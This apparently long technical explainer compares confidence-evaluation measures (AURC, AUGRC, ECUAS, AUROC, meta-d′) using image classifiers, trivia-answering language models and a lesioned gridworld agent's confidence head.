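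The researchers then ranked thirteen confidence methods on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. They resampled each test set 500 times to check that the rankings were stable. Replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets.

Some of this change comes from tuning. The researchers chose settings for several of the methods on separate validation data, using the same measure they then ranked by. They also published rankings in which they used the AUGRC to choose the settings for both measures. In those rankings, on the original test sets, the AURC and the AUGRC had the same top three methods on four of the six datasets, although the order sometimes changed. On CIFAR-10 the change was large even with the settings fixed, and the DeepGamblers score rose from eighth place to third. The choice of measure therefore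 matters in practice, but the figure of five in six probably overstates how much of the difference comes from the ranking itself.

### Estimating the AURC from a sample

All these values come from a finite test set, whereas a developer usually wants to know how the system will do on new questions from the same source. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out what the AURC would be for an unlimited supply of questions. It is an error rate in which each error has the weight

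−ln(1 − G)

where G is the share of answers whose confidence is no higher than that of the error. The weights average 1, so the AURC redistributes the ordinary error rate towards confident errors. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69. At the edge of the top 1% the weight is 4.6, at the edge of the top 0.1% it is 6.9, and it keeps growing without limit. The corresponding weight in the AUGRC is simply G, which can't exceed 1.

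Sorting and averaging, as above, is one way to estimate this quantity from a sample. A second way replaces G in the logarithm with r/(n + 1) for the answer ranked rth from the bottom of n. This always gives a slightly lower estimate, 0.120 instead of 0.128 for B. Both estimators are biased in small samples, giving too much weight to errors at the bottom of the ranking and too little to those at the top.

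Zhou and colleagues prove that both estimators converge to the true value at a rate of √(ln(n)/n), where n is the number of answers. An ordinary average converges at 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times as precise. For the AURC, increasing the sample from 100 answers to 10,000 tightens the bound by a factor of about seven. Convergence is slightly slower because the AURC gives heavy weight to the top of the ranking, where a sample contains few answers.

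They checked this by splitting test sets of images and Amazon reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 items. The error of both estimators shrank as the batches grew. An earlier approximation called SELE, which Franc and colleagues designed as a lower bound, stayed well below the true AURC at every batch size.

The weighted form also lets developers train on the AURC directly. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with an AURC-based loss, its AURC was 0.045, compared with 0.050 after fine-tuning with the usual loss. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the difference was smaller, at 0.065 compared with 0.066. In most of these runs, training with SELE as the loss worked about as well, even though SELE is a poor estimate of the AURC.

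### Confidence as a usable probability

Subtracting 0.201 from all of B's confidences leaves its AURC and AUGRC unchanged, because both measures use the confidences only to rank the answers. Traub and colleagues intend this, and they leave out the Brier score partly because it mixes calibration with ranking and partly because it requires probabilities, while some confidence scores are not probabilities.

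Estienne and colleagues consider this a major flaw, because miscalibrated confidence misleads anyone who reads it as a probability. They therefore propose ECUAS (expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems), a family of measures based on Chow's costs that averages over all costs of abstaining instead of over coverages.

Let u = 1 − c be the uncertainty of an answer, and suppose the user follows Chow's rule. At any price γ below u, the user abstains and pays γ. At higher prices, the user accepts the answer and pays 1 if it is wrong and nothing if it is right. Adding up these costs over all prices, with a weight w(γ) for each, gives the cost of that answer:

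cost = ∫₀ᵘ γ w(γ) dγ + [wrong] × ∫ᵤᴹ w(γ) dγ

Here [wrong] is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. M, the largest uncertainty that makes sense, is 1 − 1/K because the most likely of K possible answers has a probability of at least 1/K.

Estienne and colleagues use weights proportional to γⁿ⁻¹, scaled so that an answer with the maximum uncertainty costs 1. When there are very many possible answers, as for a language model writing freely, M is 1 and the cost becomes

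- for n above 0: uⁿ⁺¹ + [wrong] × (n + 1)/n × (1 − uⁿ)
- for n = 0: u − [wrong] × ln u

ECUASₙ is the average of this cost over all answers, so lower is better.

The parameter n sets how much weight the measure gives to different users, who vary in how harmful abstaining is for them relative to a mistake. With n = 1, every level of relative harm has the same weight. With n = 0, the weight is concentrated on users for whom a mistake is far worse than no answer. The penalty for a wrong answer then grows without limit as its confidence approaches 1, and Estienne and colleagues recommend this setting when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. With a large n, the weight moves to users for whom abstaining is almost as bad as a mistake. These users accept nearly every answer, so the measure approaches the error rate.

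All members of the family are proper scoring rules. If a system reports more or less confidence than it should, the user's decision changes only at prices between the true uncertainty and the reported one, and at each of those prices it changes to the more expensive option. The honest report is therefore best at every single price, and so also for any weighted sum of them. (The lottery method in the previous section works in the same way, with a randomly drawn lottery in place of the range of prices.)

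For n = 1 and very many possible answers, the cost is (1 − c)² for a right answer. For a wrong one it is (1 − c)² + 2c, which equals 1 + c². These are the Brier penalties plus 1 for each mistake, so

ECUAS₁ = Brier score + error rate

A scores 0.210 + 0.300 = 0.510 and B scores 0.225 + 0.300 = 0.525. By this measure A is the better system, the reverse of the verdict from the AURC and the AUGRC. (With only two possible answers the error rate drops out, and ECUAS₁ is four times the Brier score.)

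The table includes a version of B with 0.201 subtracted from every confidence.

| Measure | A | B | B after subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AURC | 0.300 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| AUGRC | 0.150 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| ECUAS₀ | 0.661 | 0.690 | 0.620 |
| ECUAS₁ | 0.510 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The subtraction is enough to put B ahead of A on all four measures.

### Classifiers and trivia questions

Estienne and colleagues tested the measures on existing classifiers for images, text and speech, before and after recalibration. Two of their image classifiers, ResNet20 and VGG19, behave much like A and B. VGG19 is about a hundred times larger than ResNet20, makes fewer mistakes and is more overconfident. The ECUAS values for CIFAR-100 below are scaled so that a naive system that always reports how common each category is scores 1.

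| Measure | ResNet20 | VGG19 | ResNet20, recalibrated | VGG19, recalibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE | 0.103 | 0.197 | 0.016 | 0.044 |
| AURC | 0.112 | 0.082 | 0.110 | 0.092 |
| ECUAS₀ | 0.605 | 0.970 | 0.554 | 0.501 |
| ECUAS₁ | 0.481 | 0.459 | 0.465 | 0.394 |

Before recalibration, VGG19 has a better AURC than ResNet20, but its ECUAS₀ is worse than ResNet20's and barely better than the naive system's. Recalibration nearly halves VGG19's ECUAS₀ and puts it ahead of ResNet20 on that measure. Its AURC gets slightly worse, however, because the recalibration method can change the order of the answers a little. The choice of n also matters, since VGG19 was ahead on ECUAS₁ even before recalibration.

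A version of the language model GPT-2 that sorted news articles by topic did worse still. Its ECUAS₀ was 1.005 before recalibration, so a user who applied Chow's rule to its stated probabilities would have done no better than with the naive system. Yet the logarithmic score of its full set of probabilities was 0.81 on the same relative scale, so by that measure it beat the naive system.

For language models, the researchers used TriviaQA. Studies that use it often let another language model judge whether an answer means the same as the reference answer. Estienne and colleagues found that these judgements were often wrong, so they compiled 455 questions and checked the answers by hand wherever any system's answer did not exactly match the reference text.

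The hand-checked labels changed the results considerably. Under the automatic labels, Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, appeared to be wrong on 36.9% of the questions, but the true figure was 23.7%. The automatic labels also made the wrong source of confidence look better for this model. Under them, the probability the model gave to the words of its answer had an ECUAS₀ of 0.644 (lower is better), while the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct had 0.800. With the hand-checked labels, the second source was clearly better, at 0.430 against 0.584. When an automatic judge rejects correct answers, well-founded confidence looks like overconfidence, which is penalised especially heavily when n = 0.

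The comparison that best shows the disagreement with the AURC comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite:

| Source of confidence | Error rate | AURC | ECUAS₀ | ECUAS₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.119 | 0.025 | 0.272 | 0.182 |
| Stated confidence | 0.108 | 0.024 | 0.462 | 0.188 |

The two sources score the same on the AURC. On ECUAS₀, the score is much better for the first source, whose confidences are better calibrated and rank the answers slightly better. The first source scores only slightly better on ECUAS₁, because the second comes with fewer mistakes. The number of mistakes differs because asking for a confidence changes the prompt, which changes some of the answers.

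These differences depend on few errors. At an error rate of 12%, a model makes about 54 mistakes on 455 questions, and the strongest model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made around 20. With n = 0, a handful of mistakes made with near certainty can decide the result, as they can with the AURC. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of exactly 100% would have an infinite penalty unless the software caps it. Not all the AURC values in the comparison are reliable either. The value for Ministral's stated confidence is 0.673, but a system that is wrong on 23.1% of questions can't score above about 0.57, even with its mistakes in the worst possible order.

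The derivation also implies that, under Chow's rule, a language model's confidence in an answer should be the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The probability of any one wording is usually lower. Other researchers had already found that grouping answers by meaning gives better confidence scores, and Estienne and colleagues offer this argument as the theoretical reason.

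### Setting the threshold from data or from the number

Estienne and colleagues concede that their measures may not suit a user who sets the threshold by experiment and doesn't need a meaningful number. For example, a hospital that tests a system on a thousand of its own labelled scans can choose the threshold with the lowest cost on those scans. The hospital doesn't care whether that threshold is 0.92 or 0.72, and a measure that penalizes B for its inflated scale would lead it to choose the wrong system.

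Someone who asks a language model a single question has no labelled data and can only take its stated confidence at face value. The same is true of a program that combines confidences from several systems, or a user for whom a wrong answer matters more on some questions than on others. B's good ranking is of little use to them until someone recalibrates its confidences.

Chow's costs allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of user. If every price between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average cost per question is half of ECUAS₁, which is 0.255 for A and 0.263 for a user who takes B's confidences at face value. A user who instead picks the best threshold for B at every price pays 0.208. That is exactly half the ECUAS₁ of B after the isotonic recalibration described earlier, because ideal recalibration and ideal thresholds lead to the same decisions. (Like that recalibration, the 0.208 flatters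 B.)

The AURC and AUGRC don't measure the loss to a user with ideal thresholds either, because they average over coverages, including those that nobody would choose. Such a user would lose only 0.194 with system C, less than with B, although both measures rank C below B. C's first answer is wrong, so no one would stop there, but the AURC gives that point the same weight as any other. The AUGRC reduces the effect by dividing the one error by all ten questions instead of by the one answered.

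A developer with spare labelled data can compute ECUAS twice, once with the original confidences and once after recalibrating them on separate data. The second value estimates how useful the ranking is to a user who can set thresholds well, and the difference between the two is what a user loses by treating the original confidences as accurate. Recalibration lowers ECUAS₁ from 0.525 to 0.417 for B and leaves it unchanged for A.

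## A gridworld agent whose confidence head lost its input

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) trained small agents to make a decision and give a confidence level for it, then removed the only input to the part of the network that produces the confidence. Removing or overwriting part of a trained network without retraining it is called a *lesion*. After the lesion, the agents made the right decision about as often as before, but each agent's confidence became practically the same on every trial.

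Phua wanted to test higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. He likens the lesioned agents to people with blindsight, but says none of his agents are conscious. The experiment is informative about confidence whether or not these theories are right, because the network is small enough to trace how the confidence lost its information and to check how each measure changes as a result.

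### The task and the network

The agent moves around a *gridworld*, a simulated room made of squares. It sees a 7 × 7 patch of the room and can take seven actions, such as turning or moving forward. One of two cues appears briefly in one part of the room, and noise makes some cues harder to identify than others. The agent then goes to one of two response zones to indicate which cue it saw.

On half of the trials, a flag then prompts the agent to output a confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which earns 1 point if the decision was right and loses 1 point if it was wrong. Any lower confidence counts as opting out and scores 0. This is the payoff rule from the betting experiments with L = 1, and 0.5 is the threshold that maximizes expected points.

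Four components of the network matter for the lesion.

| Component | What it reads | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | Activity of a recurrent layer, which carries information from step to step | Four memory slots of 16 numbers each |
| Self-model | The recurrent layer, the workspace, the scores for the seven actions, and two measures of uncertainty | A summary of these inputs |
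| Action policy | The workspace | A score for each action |
| Confidence head | The self-model's summary and nothing else | A confidence between 0 and 1 |

The self-model receives 89 numbers. Its summary consists of 64 numbers, but in the trained agents these varied in only about two independent ways. The action policy in this experiment reads the workspace directly, so that a lesion to the self-model doesn't interfere with the agent's decisions. In another of Phua's experiments, the policy read the self-model's summary instead.

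### Training

The agents learned to act by imitating a hand-written program that always gave the right action, not by betting for points. Training ran for 4,000 episodes of up to 32 steps. The program was given the cue's identity, but the agents had to infer it from a noisy view, so even a well-trained agent made mistakes. An extra training signal taught the workspace to retain information about the cue until the agent needed it.

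The confidence head learned from the agent's own record of right and wrong decisions. Its loss was the cross-entropy, which for a confidence c is

−ln c if the decision was right, and −ln(1 − c) if it was wrong

This is the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. Phua defined "right" by the action the agent was about to take, so the head learned to predict the agent's mistakes rather than the program's behaviour.

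Phua trained 20 agents with different random seeds, which set such things as the network's starting values. Phua would have excluded any agent that matched the program's actions on less than 95% of steps in new episodes. Most of those steps involve walking around the room, so an agent could pass this test and still misidentify a fair number of cues.

### Results of the lesion

Phua tested each trained agent twice, once intact and once with zeros in place of the self-model's summary. The figures are averages over the 20 agents.

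| Measure | Intact | Lesioned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | varies between trials | about 0.54 throughout |

The AUROC fell by 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.45), while accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points. If the policy doesn't read the summary, the agent should act identically in the same episode with the same noise, so the change in accuracy probably comes from differences between the two sets of test episodes. However, one of Phua's descriptions is compatible with the policy also reading the summary to some extent.

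Phua calls the result a loss of "metacognitive calibration", but the AUROC measures discrimination. Phua also plots accuracy against confidence and reports that they rise together in the intact agents, which is compatible with good calibration but doesn't establish it.

Phua also describes the pattern as a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists normally use that term when two lesions have opposite effects, for example when one impairs speech but not comprehension and another does the reverse. Phua's lesion removes informative confidence and leaves decisions intact, but he has no second lesion that impairs decisions and leaves confidence informative.

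### Why the confidence became constant

A trained head computes a fixed function of its input. Replacing the summary with zeros makes the input the same on every trial, so the output is the same too. This would be true of any head, however large or well trained.

A constant confidence also makes the ROC curve a diagonal line. If the threshold for "high" confidence is below 0.54, every trial counts as high, so the hit rate and the false alarm rate are both 1. If the threshold is above 0.54, no trial does, so both rates are 0. These are the curve's only two points, and the area under the straight line between them is 0.5.

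This explains why the AUROC was 0.50 in every lesioned agent. Confidence that varied at random would also have an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but individual agents would score above or below it. For example, in a test of 200 trials with 23 mistakes, random confidence gives AUROCs with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Twenty results of exactly 0.50 therefore suggest that confidence didn't vary within an agent. The small spread in confidence that Phua reports (a standard deviation of 0.02 around 0.54) must then come mostly from differences between agents.

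The constant is an extreme case of a more general limit, which information theorists call the data-processing inequality: the output of a function can't carry more information about something than its input does. For example, suppose a head receives only one of two signals, "clear cue" or "faint cue", and that 100 trials turn out like this:

| Signal | Right decisions | Wrong decisions | Share right |
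| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear cue | 76 | 4 | 95% |
| Faint cue | 12 | 8 | 60% |

The head performs best when it gives higher confidence to trials with a clear cue. Of the 88 × 12 = 1,056 pairs of a right and a wrong decision, 608 are then in the correct order and 400 are ties, for an AUROC of 0.77. The AUROC is 0.5 if the head gives clear and faint cues the same confidence, and 0.23 if it gives faint cues higher confidence. More layers or more training can't raise the AUROC above 0.77, because the head can't distinguish the four mistakes on clear cues from the 76 right decisions on clear cues.

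Phua's lesion reduces the number of possible signals from many to one, and the upper limit on the AUROC falls to 0.5.

### Why the constant was 0.54

The lesioned agents were right 88% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.88 would have been perfectly calibrated on average. It would also have given the lowest cross-entropy of any constant, because the best constant under a strictly proper score is the overall accuracy. But the head was never trained on a constant input.

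A simplified head with a single layer shows where a number like 0.54 comes from. It multiplies the summary z by learned weights w, adds a learned offset b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

c = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

With z set to zero, only the offset remains. An output of 0.54 corresponds to b = 0.16, while 0.88 would require b to be about 2.0. During training, w·z made up the difference on a typical trial. The loss depended only on the total, so the offset did not have to be a sensible confidence by itself. A head with no offset would output 0.5, so these heads had apparently learned to rely mainly on their weights. A head with several layers has more offsets, but when its input is all zeros, its output also depends only on values that training adjusted for other inputs.

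The lesion therefore damaged both discrimination and calibration. The loss of discrimination follows from the wiring and would have been the same with any constant. The underconfidence, with 0.54 stated and 0.88 correct, came from the values the offsets happened to have. A developer could fix the calibration by changing one number, but the agent's confidence would then be like System A's, calibrated but uninformative.

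### What the measures register

Phua gives seed averages and not the results of single trials, so the following figures are only approximate. For the AUGRC, the formula from Traub and colleagues needs only accuracy and AUROC. The intact agent's score is

0.08 × 0.885 × 0.115 + 0.115²/2 = 0.015

The lesioned agent's confidence is uninformative, so its AUGRC is half its error rate, or 0.059. Averaged over all coverages, the lesion therefore raises undetected errors from about 1.5% of all trials to about 5.9%. The lowest possible AUGRC at 88.5% accuracy is 0.007.

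The Brier score reflects both kinds of damage. If p is the accuracy and c is 0.54, the formula from the first section gives the lesioned agent a score of 0.104 + 0.117 = 0.221. The second term would disappear if the constant were 0.88, so more than half of the penalty comes from the arbitrary offset.

The lesion makes much less difference to the points earned. A confidence of 0.54 is above the betting threshold, so the lesioned agent bets every time and earns 0.882 − 0.118 = 0.76 points per wager. Intact agents opted out on 4.4% of trials in one of Phua's evaluations. They would earn 0.885 − 0.071 = 0.81 if all of those trials would have been mistakes, 0.74 if they had opted out at random, and 0.77 if they had always bet.

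With equal stakes, an agent that is right 88% of the time should bet on nearly every trial, so accurate confidence can add little to its earnings. The result also depends on whether the arbitrary constant falls above or below 0.5. At 0.49, the lesioned agent would never bet and would earn nothing, with the same accuracy and AUROC. The comparison with blindsight is also weaker here, because GY bet high after fewer than half of his correct decisions, while an agent whose confidence is fixed at 0.54 bets after all of them.

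With a higher penalty, the underconfidence substantially lowers the agent's score. If a wrong bet loses 3 points, the confidence threshold for betting is 0.75 and the lesioned agent always opts out. With a constant confidence of 0.88, it would bet every time and average 0.882 − 3 × 0.118 = 0.53 points.

Phua labels one panel of his results "wagering utility (AURC)" and says that the intact agents reach higher selective accuracy, but he gives no value in the text. The lesioned agents' expected AURC is their error rate, 0.118. The intact agents' AURC can't be calculated from their accuracy and AUROC, because it depends on where their mistakes fall in the confidence ranking. AURC also doesn't measure what the agents earn from their wagers, since a lesioned agent with a confidence of 0.49 would have the same AURC as one with a confidence of 0.54.

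### Zeros, shuffling and retraining

Setting an input to zero is one way to remove it. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists several others that researchers use to explain models' outputs, including averaging the output over many possible values of the missing input. The table compares the effects using the clear and faint cues from the example above. The intact head outputs 0.95 for a clear cue and 0.60 for a faint one. The value of 0.54 in the second row comes from Phua's agents.

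| What happens to the input | Confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.95 or 0.60 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.086 |
| Zeros replace it | always 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.221 |
| Values from other trials replace it | 0.95 or 0.60, at random | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| The output is averaged over its possible values | always 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.106 |
| The head is retrained without it | always 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.106 |

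The figures in the third row are expected averages. Every method of removing the input brings the AUROC to 0.5, but calibration depends entirely on the method. A loss of calibration after a lesion may therefore be due to the replacement value.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make a similar distinction for components inside a network. Replacing a component's value can hurt performance by deleting information. It can also hurt performance by what they call *spoofing*, where the new value makes the rest of the network respond as if to a different input, or to a kind of input it has never received. In Phua's experiment the zeros do both. They delete the information the head used, and the head responds to them as it would to a trial on which the agent is unsure.

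Li and Janson address this by searching for the constant that increases the average loss least. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower average loss, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and a mixture can't have a lower average loss than its best constant. When they removed single components of the small language model GPT-2, the best constant typically increased the loss by only 11% as much as zeros did, and 18% as much as values from other inputs did. Most of the components' apparent importance had therefore come from the replacement. For Phua's head, the best constant would be whichever input makes it report about 0.88, if there is one.

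Phua also replaced the self-model's summary with noise, or shuffled it, and the AUROC again fell to about 0.50. He takes this to confirm that the head needs the specific content of the summary and not just some activity in that pathway. The result does rule out zeros being a special case. But by the argument above, any replacement unrelated to the trial must produce the same result. With shuffled summaries, the agents would even have scored slightly lower than with zeros, because they would have opted out at random on 4.4% of trials instead of always betting.

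*Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) traces a well-known weakness of permuting to extrapolation. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy to predict something, shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men, and the model has to make predictions for cases that never occurred in its training data. In the paper's simulations, where two of ten inputs were strongly correlated, random forests and neural networks ranked those two as more important than three others with the same or a similar true effect on the outcome, while linear models did not. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats the warning and proposes restricted permutations that stay closer to the real data.

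This problem largely doesn't affect Phua's head because it has only one source of input. If each trial receives the complete summary from another trial, the head's inputs are all summaries that really occur. Shuffling each of the 64 numbers separately would create combinations the head had never received.

Hooker and Mentch recommend, among other remedies, removing an input and training a new model without it. Zeroing or shuffling an input shows whether the trained model relies on it, while retraining shows whether a model could work without it. If another input contains the same information, a model can rely heavily on the first and still perform just as well when retrained without it. Retraining also takes more work, and covering every subset of n inputs requires 2ⁿ models. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares 80 ways of explaining models by removal, trained a separate model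 for every subset on only one of its datasets.

### Switching off the workspace

In another test, Phua left the self-model and the confidence head in place and switched off the workspace. He wanted to know whether the confidence head, without its input, would report high confidence because nothing contradicted it. The AUROC fell to 0.492, with a standard deviation of 0.058 across the 20 agents, and the agents opted out on 13.6% of trials instead of 4.4%.

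The confidence still varied in this case because the self-model received the recurrent layer, the action scores and the uncertainty measures. But the action policy also reads the workspace, so this lesion affects the decisions too. If an agent without a workspace picks a response zone at random, chance determines whether it is right, and no confidence head can predict that. The AUROC alone therefore can't show whether the monitor failed or there was nothing left for it to predict.

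Phua concludes that the lesion doesn't produce "uninhibited" high confidence. Yet the agents still bet on 86.4% of trials, so their confidence was above 0.5 on those trials. If they were only guessing, a calibrated head would have reported about 0.5, and the bets would have earned nothing on average. Phua doesn't give the agents' accuracy without the workspace for this task, so we can't tell whether they were overconfident.

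For this comparison, Phua reports an AUROC of 0.856 (standard deviation 0.180) for the intact agents instead of 0.92, because a few of them made no mistakes in the evaluation. AUROC is computed from pairs of correct and wrong decisions, so it is undefined for those agents, and Phua entered 0.50 for them. If three of the 20 agents made no mistakes and the rest averaged 0.92, the overall mean would be 0.857, which is close to the reported 0.856.

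Entering 0.50 for a perfect agent treats its confidence as useless, so an agent can lower its score by correcting its last mistake. Leaving such agents out is more sensible, as long as the researcher reports how many there were. The perfect scores also suggest that the evaluation was short. An agent that is right 88.5% of the time makes 16 correct decisions in a row about once in seven attempts, but almost never makes 100 in a row.

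### What the wiring guarantees

The obvious objection is that the main result follows from the network's architecture. The policy doesn't depend on the self-model, so the lesion couldn't affect accuracy much. The confidence head's only input is the self-model, so the lesion had to make its confidence constant. An untrained network with the same connections would also have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 after the lesion.

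Phua replies to a related worry, that the self-model might only have learned to predict the behaviour of the program it imitated. He points out that the program plays no part in the tests, and that the head was trained to predict whether the agent's own decision was correct. These points answer that worry well, but they don't address the wiring. He comes closer to addressing it in a later experiment comparing different kinds of agent, where he notes that the AUROC is near 0.5 for every agent without a self-model and so partly reflects the design. He leaves the AUROC out of his main combined score for that reason.

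The wiring doesn't guarantee the intact agents' AUROC of 0.92, which shows that the network contained a good deal of information about its own mistakes and that the self-model learned to pass it on. The lesion confirms that the head had no other source for this information. But Phua set out to test the stronger hypothesis that accurate confidence *requires* the self-model to represent the workspace again in a separate summary. Removing the summary can't test this, because the head has no other input.

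The experiment lacks a control in which a confidence head reads the workspace directly and is trained with the same loss for the same number of episodes. Phua's agents without a self-model can't serve as this control, because he applied the correctness loss only to agents that had one. For a fair comparison, the new head should also get the self-model's other inputs, which are the recurrent layer, the action scores and the uncertainty measures. Together with the workspace, these make four sources, which have only 15 non-empty combinations. The agents are small, so it should be feasible to train a head on each combination.

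One result suggests that a direct head would do fairly well. Phua compared the self-model's summary with one from principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most and ignores correctness. With the same effective number of dimensions, the self-model predicted correctness better, by 5.1% in AUROC. Phua sees this advantage as evidence that the self-model selects what matters for confidence. But the result also means that a summary that ignored correctness kept most of the useful information.

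One agent failed to develop informative confidence even with its self-model intact, and its AUROC was about 0.5. Phua found that average activity in its workspace hardly differed between right and wrong decisions, and concluded that the self-model can't extract information that the workspace doesn't contain. But he also reports that a linear probe on the workspace did better than the self-model in this agent. The workspace must have contained some information that the self-model lost, which is possible because a combination of many numbers can be informative even when no single average differs. For this agent, a direct connection would apparently have been better.

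The action scores are another likely source. Imitating a program that always picks one action amounts to training the policy's probabilities with a logarithmic score, so the probability of the chosen action should partly indicate how likely that action is to be right. Phua weighted some rare actions up to twenty times more heavily during training, which distorts these probabilities, but they could still rank the decisions usefully. The lesion doesn't change the policy, so the scores remain available. A user who could see them might still pick out many of the agent's likely mistakes, even with the confidence head stuck at 0.54.

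Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, built a network that comes close to the missing control. An encoder processes an image and passes the result to two output layers. One classifies the image, and the other learns to output 1 if the classification is right and 0 if it is wrong. The network has no separate self-model. The researchers trained 100 such networks on handwritten digits and small photographs with varying contrast and noise, and found that the networks' confidence resembled people's in several respects.

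People are more confident when an image has both a stronger signal and more noise, even if they are no more accurate. Webb and colleagues' networks had the same bias, so a confidence head trained with a sensible target on its own mistakes can still be miscalibrated for some kinds of input. Webb and colleagues explain the bias as the best response to the training images, and it changed predictably when they changed those images. They also report that the model accounts for some features resembling blindsight after damage to the visual cortex. Phua's agents were meant to reproduce blindsight with a self-model.

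In another version, the network learned from rewards to judge the orientation of a pattern, and could opt out for a small guaranteed reward. Its rate of opting out showed the same bias. Phua leaves open whether agents can learn calibrated confidence from reward alone, without being told which decisions were correct. The opt-out version suggests that a network can at least learn from rewards when to decline, though in a much simpler task than navigating a room.

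We can't tell from these networks whether a self-model helps, because Webb and colleagues had no reason to train a second set with one. Phua's third experiment shows how much such a comparison can matter. Agents with a self-model tolerated far more noise in the workspace than agents without one. Phua attributes this tolerance to the agents' architecture and training as a whole, because it remained when he switched the self-model off and let the policy read the workspace.

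## Separating self-monitoring from task skill in language models

Phua's lesion barely changed his agents' accuracy, so the fall in their AUROC must have come from their confidence. But two language models usually differ in skill, which makes their AUROCs harder to compare. Fleming and Lau point out that a person who performs at chance on a two-choice task can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones, just as an agent that picks a response zone at random can't. A more skilled person has better evidence, and confidence based on that evidence can reach a higher AUROC.

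Accuracy and AUROC tend to rise together in language models. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between them across 102 versions of open-weight models on a reading-comprehension test. A developer who picks the model with the highest AUROC may therefore just be picking the one best at the task.

### Signal detection theory and meta-d′

Psychologists separate skill from self-monitoring with *signal detection theory*. Suppose a model must classify a film review as positive or negative. The theory assumes that each review gives the model some amount of evidence x, which is higher on average for positive reviews. Within each kind of review, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "positive" when x exceeds a criterion c. The distance between the centres of the two curves, *d′* ("d prime"), measures the model's skill, and c measures its preference for one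 answer over the other.

Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H, the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive, and the false alarm rate F, the share of negative reviews that it calls positive:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. If H is 93.3% and F is 6.7%, the positions are 1.5 and −1.5, so d′ is 3 and c is 0.

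An ideal observer bases its confidence on how far x is from the criterion, so the highest AUROC it can reach depends on d′. The values below assume that c is 0 and that confidence can take any value.

| d′ | Accuracy | Highest AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

*Meta-d′*, which Maniscalco and Lau developed, works in the opposite direction. It starts from the confidence ratings and is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the *M-ratio*, a measure of metacognitive efficiency:

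M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers. The ratio can exceed 1 if the system obtains more evidence after answering. Some researchers instead use the difference between meta-d′ and d′, which Liu and colleagues list as M-diff.

For example, suppose model X has a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.66. This is the most its evidence allows, so its meta-d′ is 1 and its M-ratio is 1. Model Y has a d′ of 3 and an AUROC of 0.73, about what an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5 would get, so its M-ratio is 0.5. Y has the higher AUROC but wastes much of its evidence. (In practice, researchers fit meta-d′ to the full pattern of ratings rather than reading it off the AUROC.)

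### Three models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this method to three models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three tasks, each with two possible answers, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models saw each sentence in a new conversation and gave an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

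The researchers used 10,000 sentences for each estimate, and 20,000 for the sentiment task. A model with a d′ above 3 makes few mistakes, so estimating its meta-d′ precisely takes more trials. They fitted meta-d′ with *HMeta-d*, a Bayesian method.

| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
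| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are reliably below 1, so no model's confidence reflected all the evidence it had. Within a task, AUROC and M-ratio mostly ranked the models the same way, but the two measures gave different results across tasks. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.87 for sentiment and 0.73 for speech or writing, but its M-ratio hardly changed. The same was true of DeepSeek. Mistral's M-ratio did fall, from 0.90 for sentiment to 0.77 and 0.69 for the other tasks, so a model's M-ratio on one task doesn't always carry over to another.

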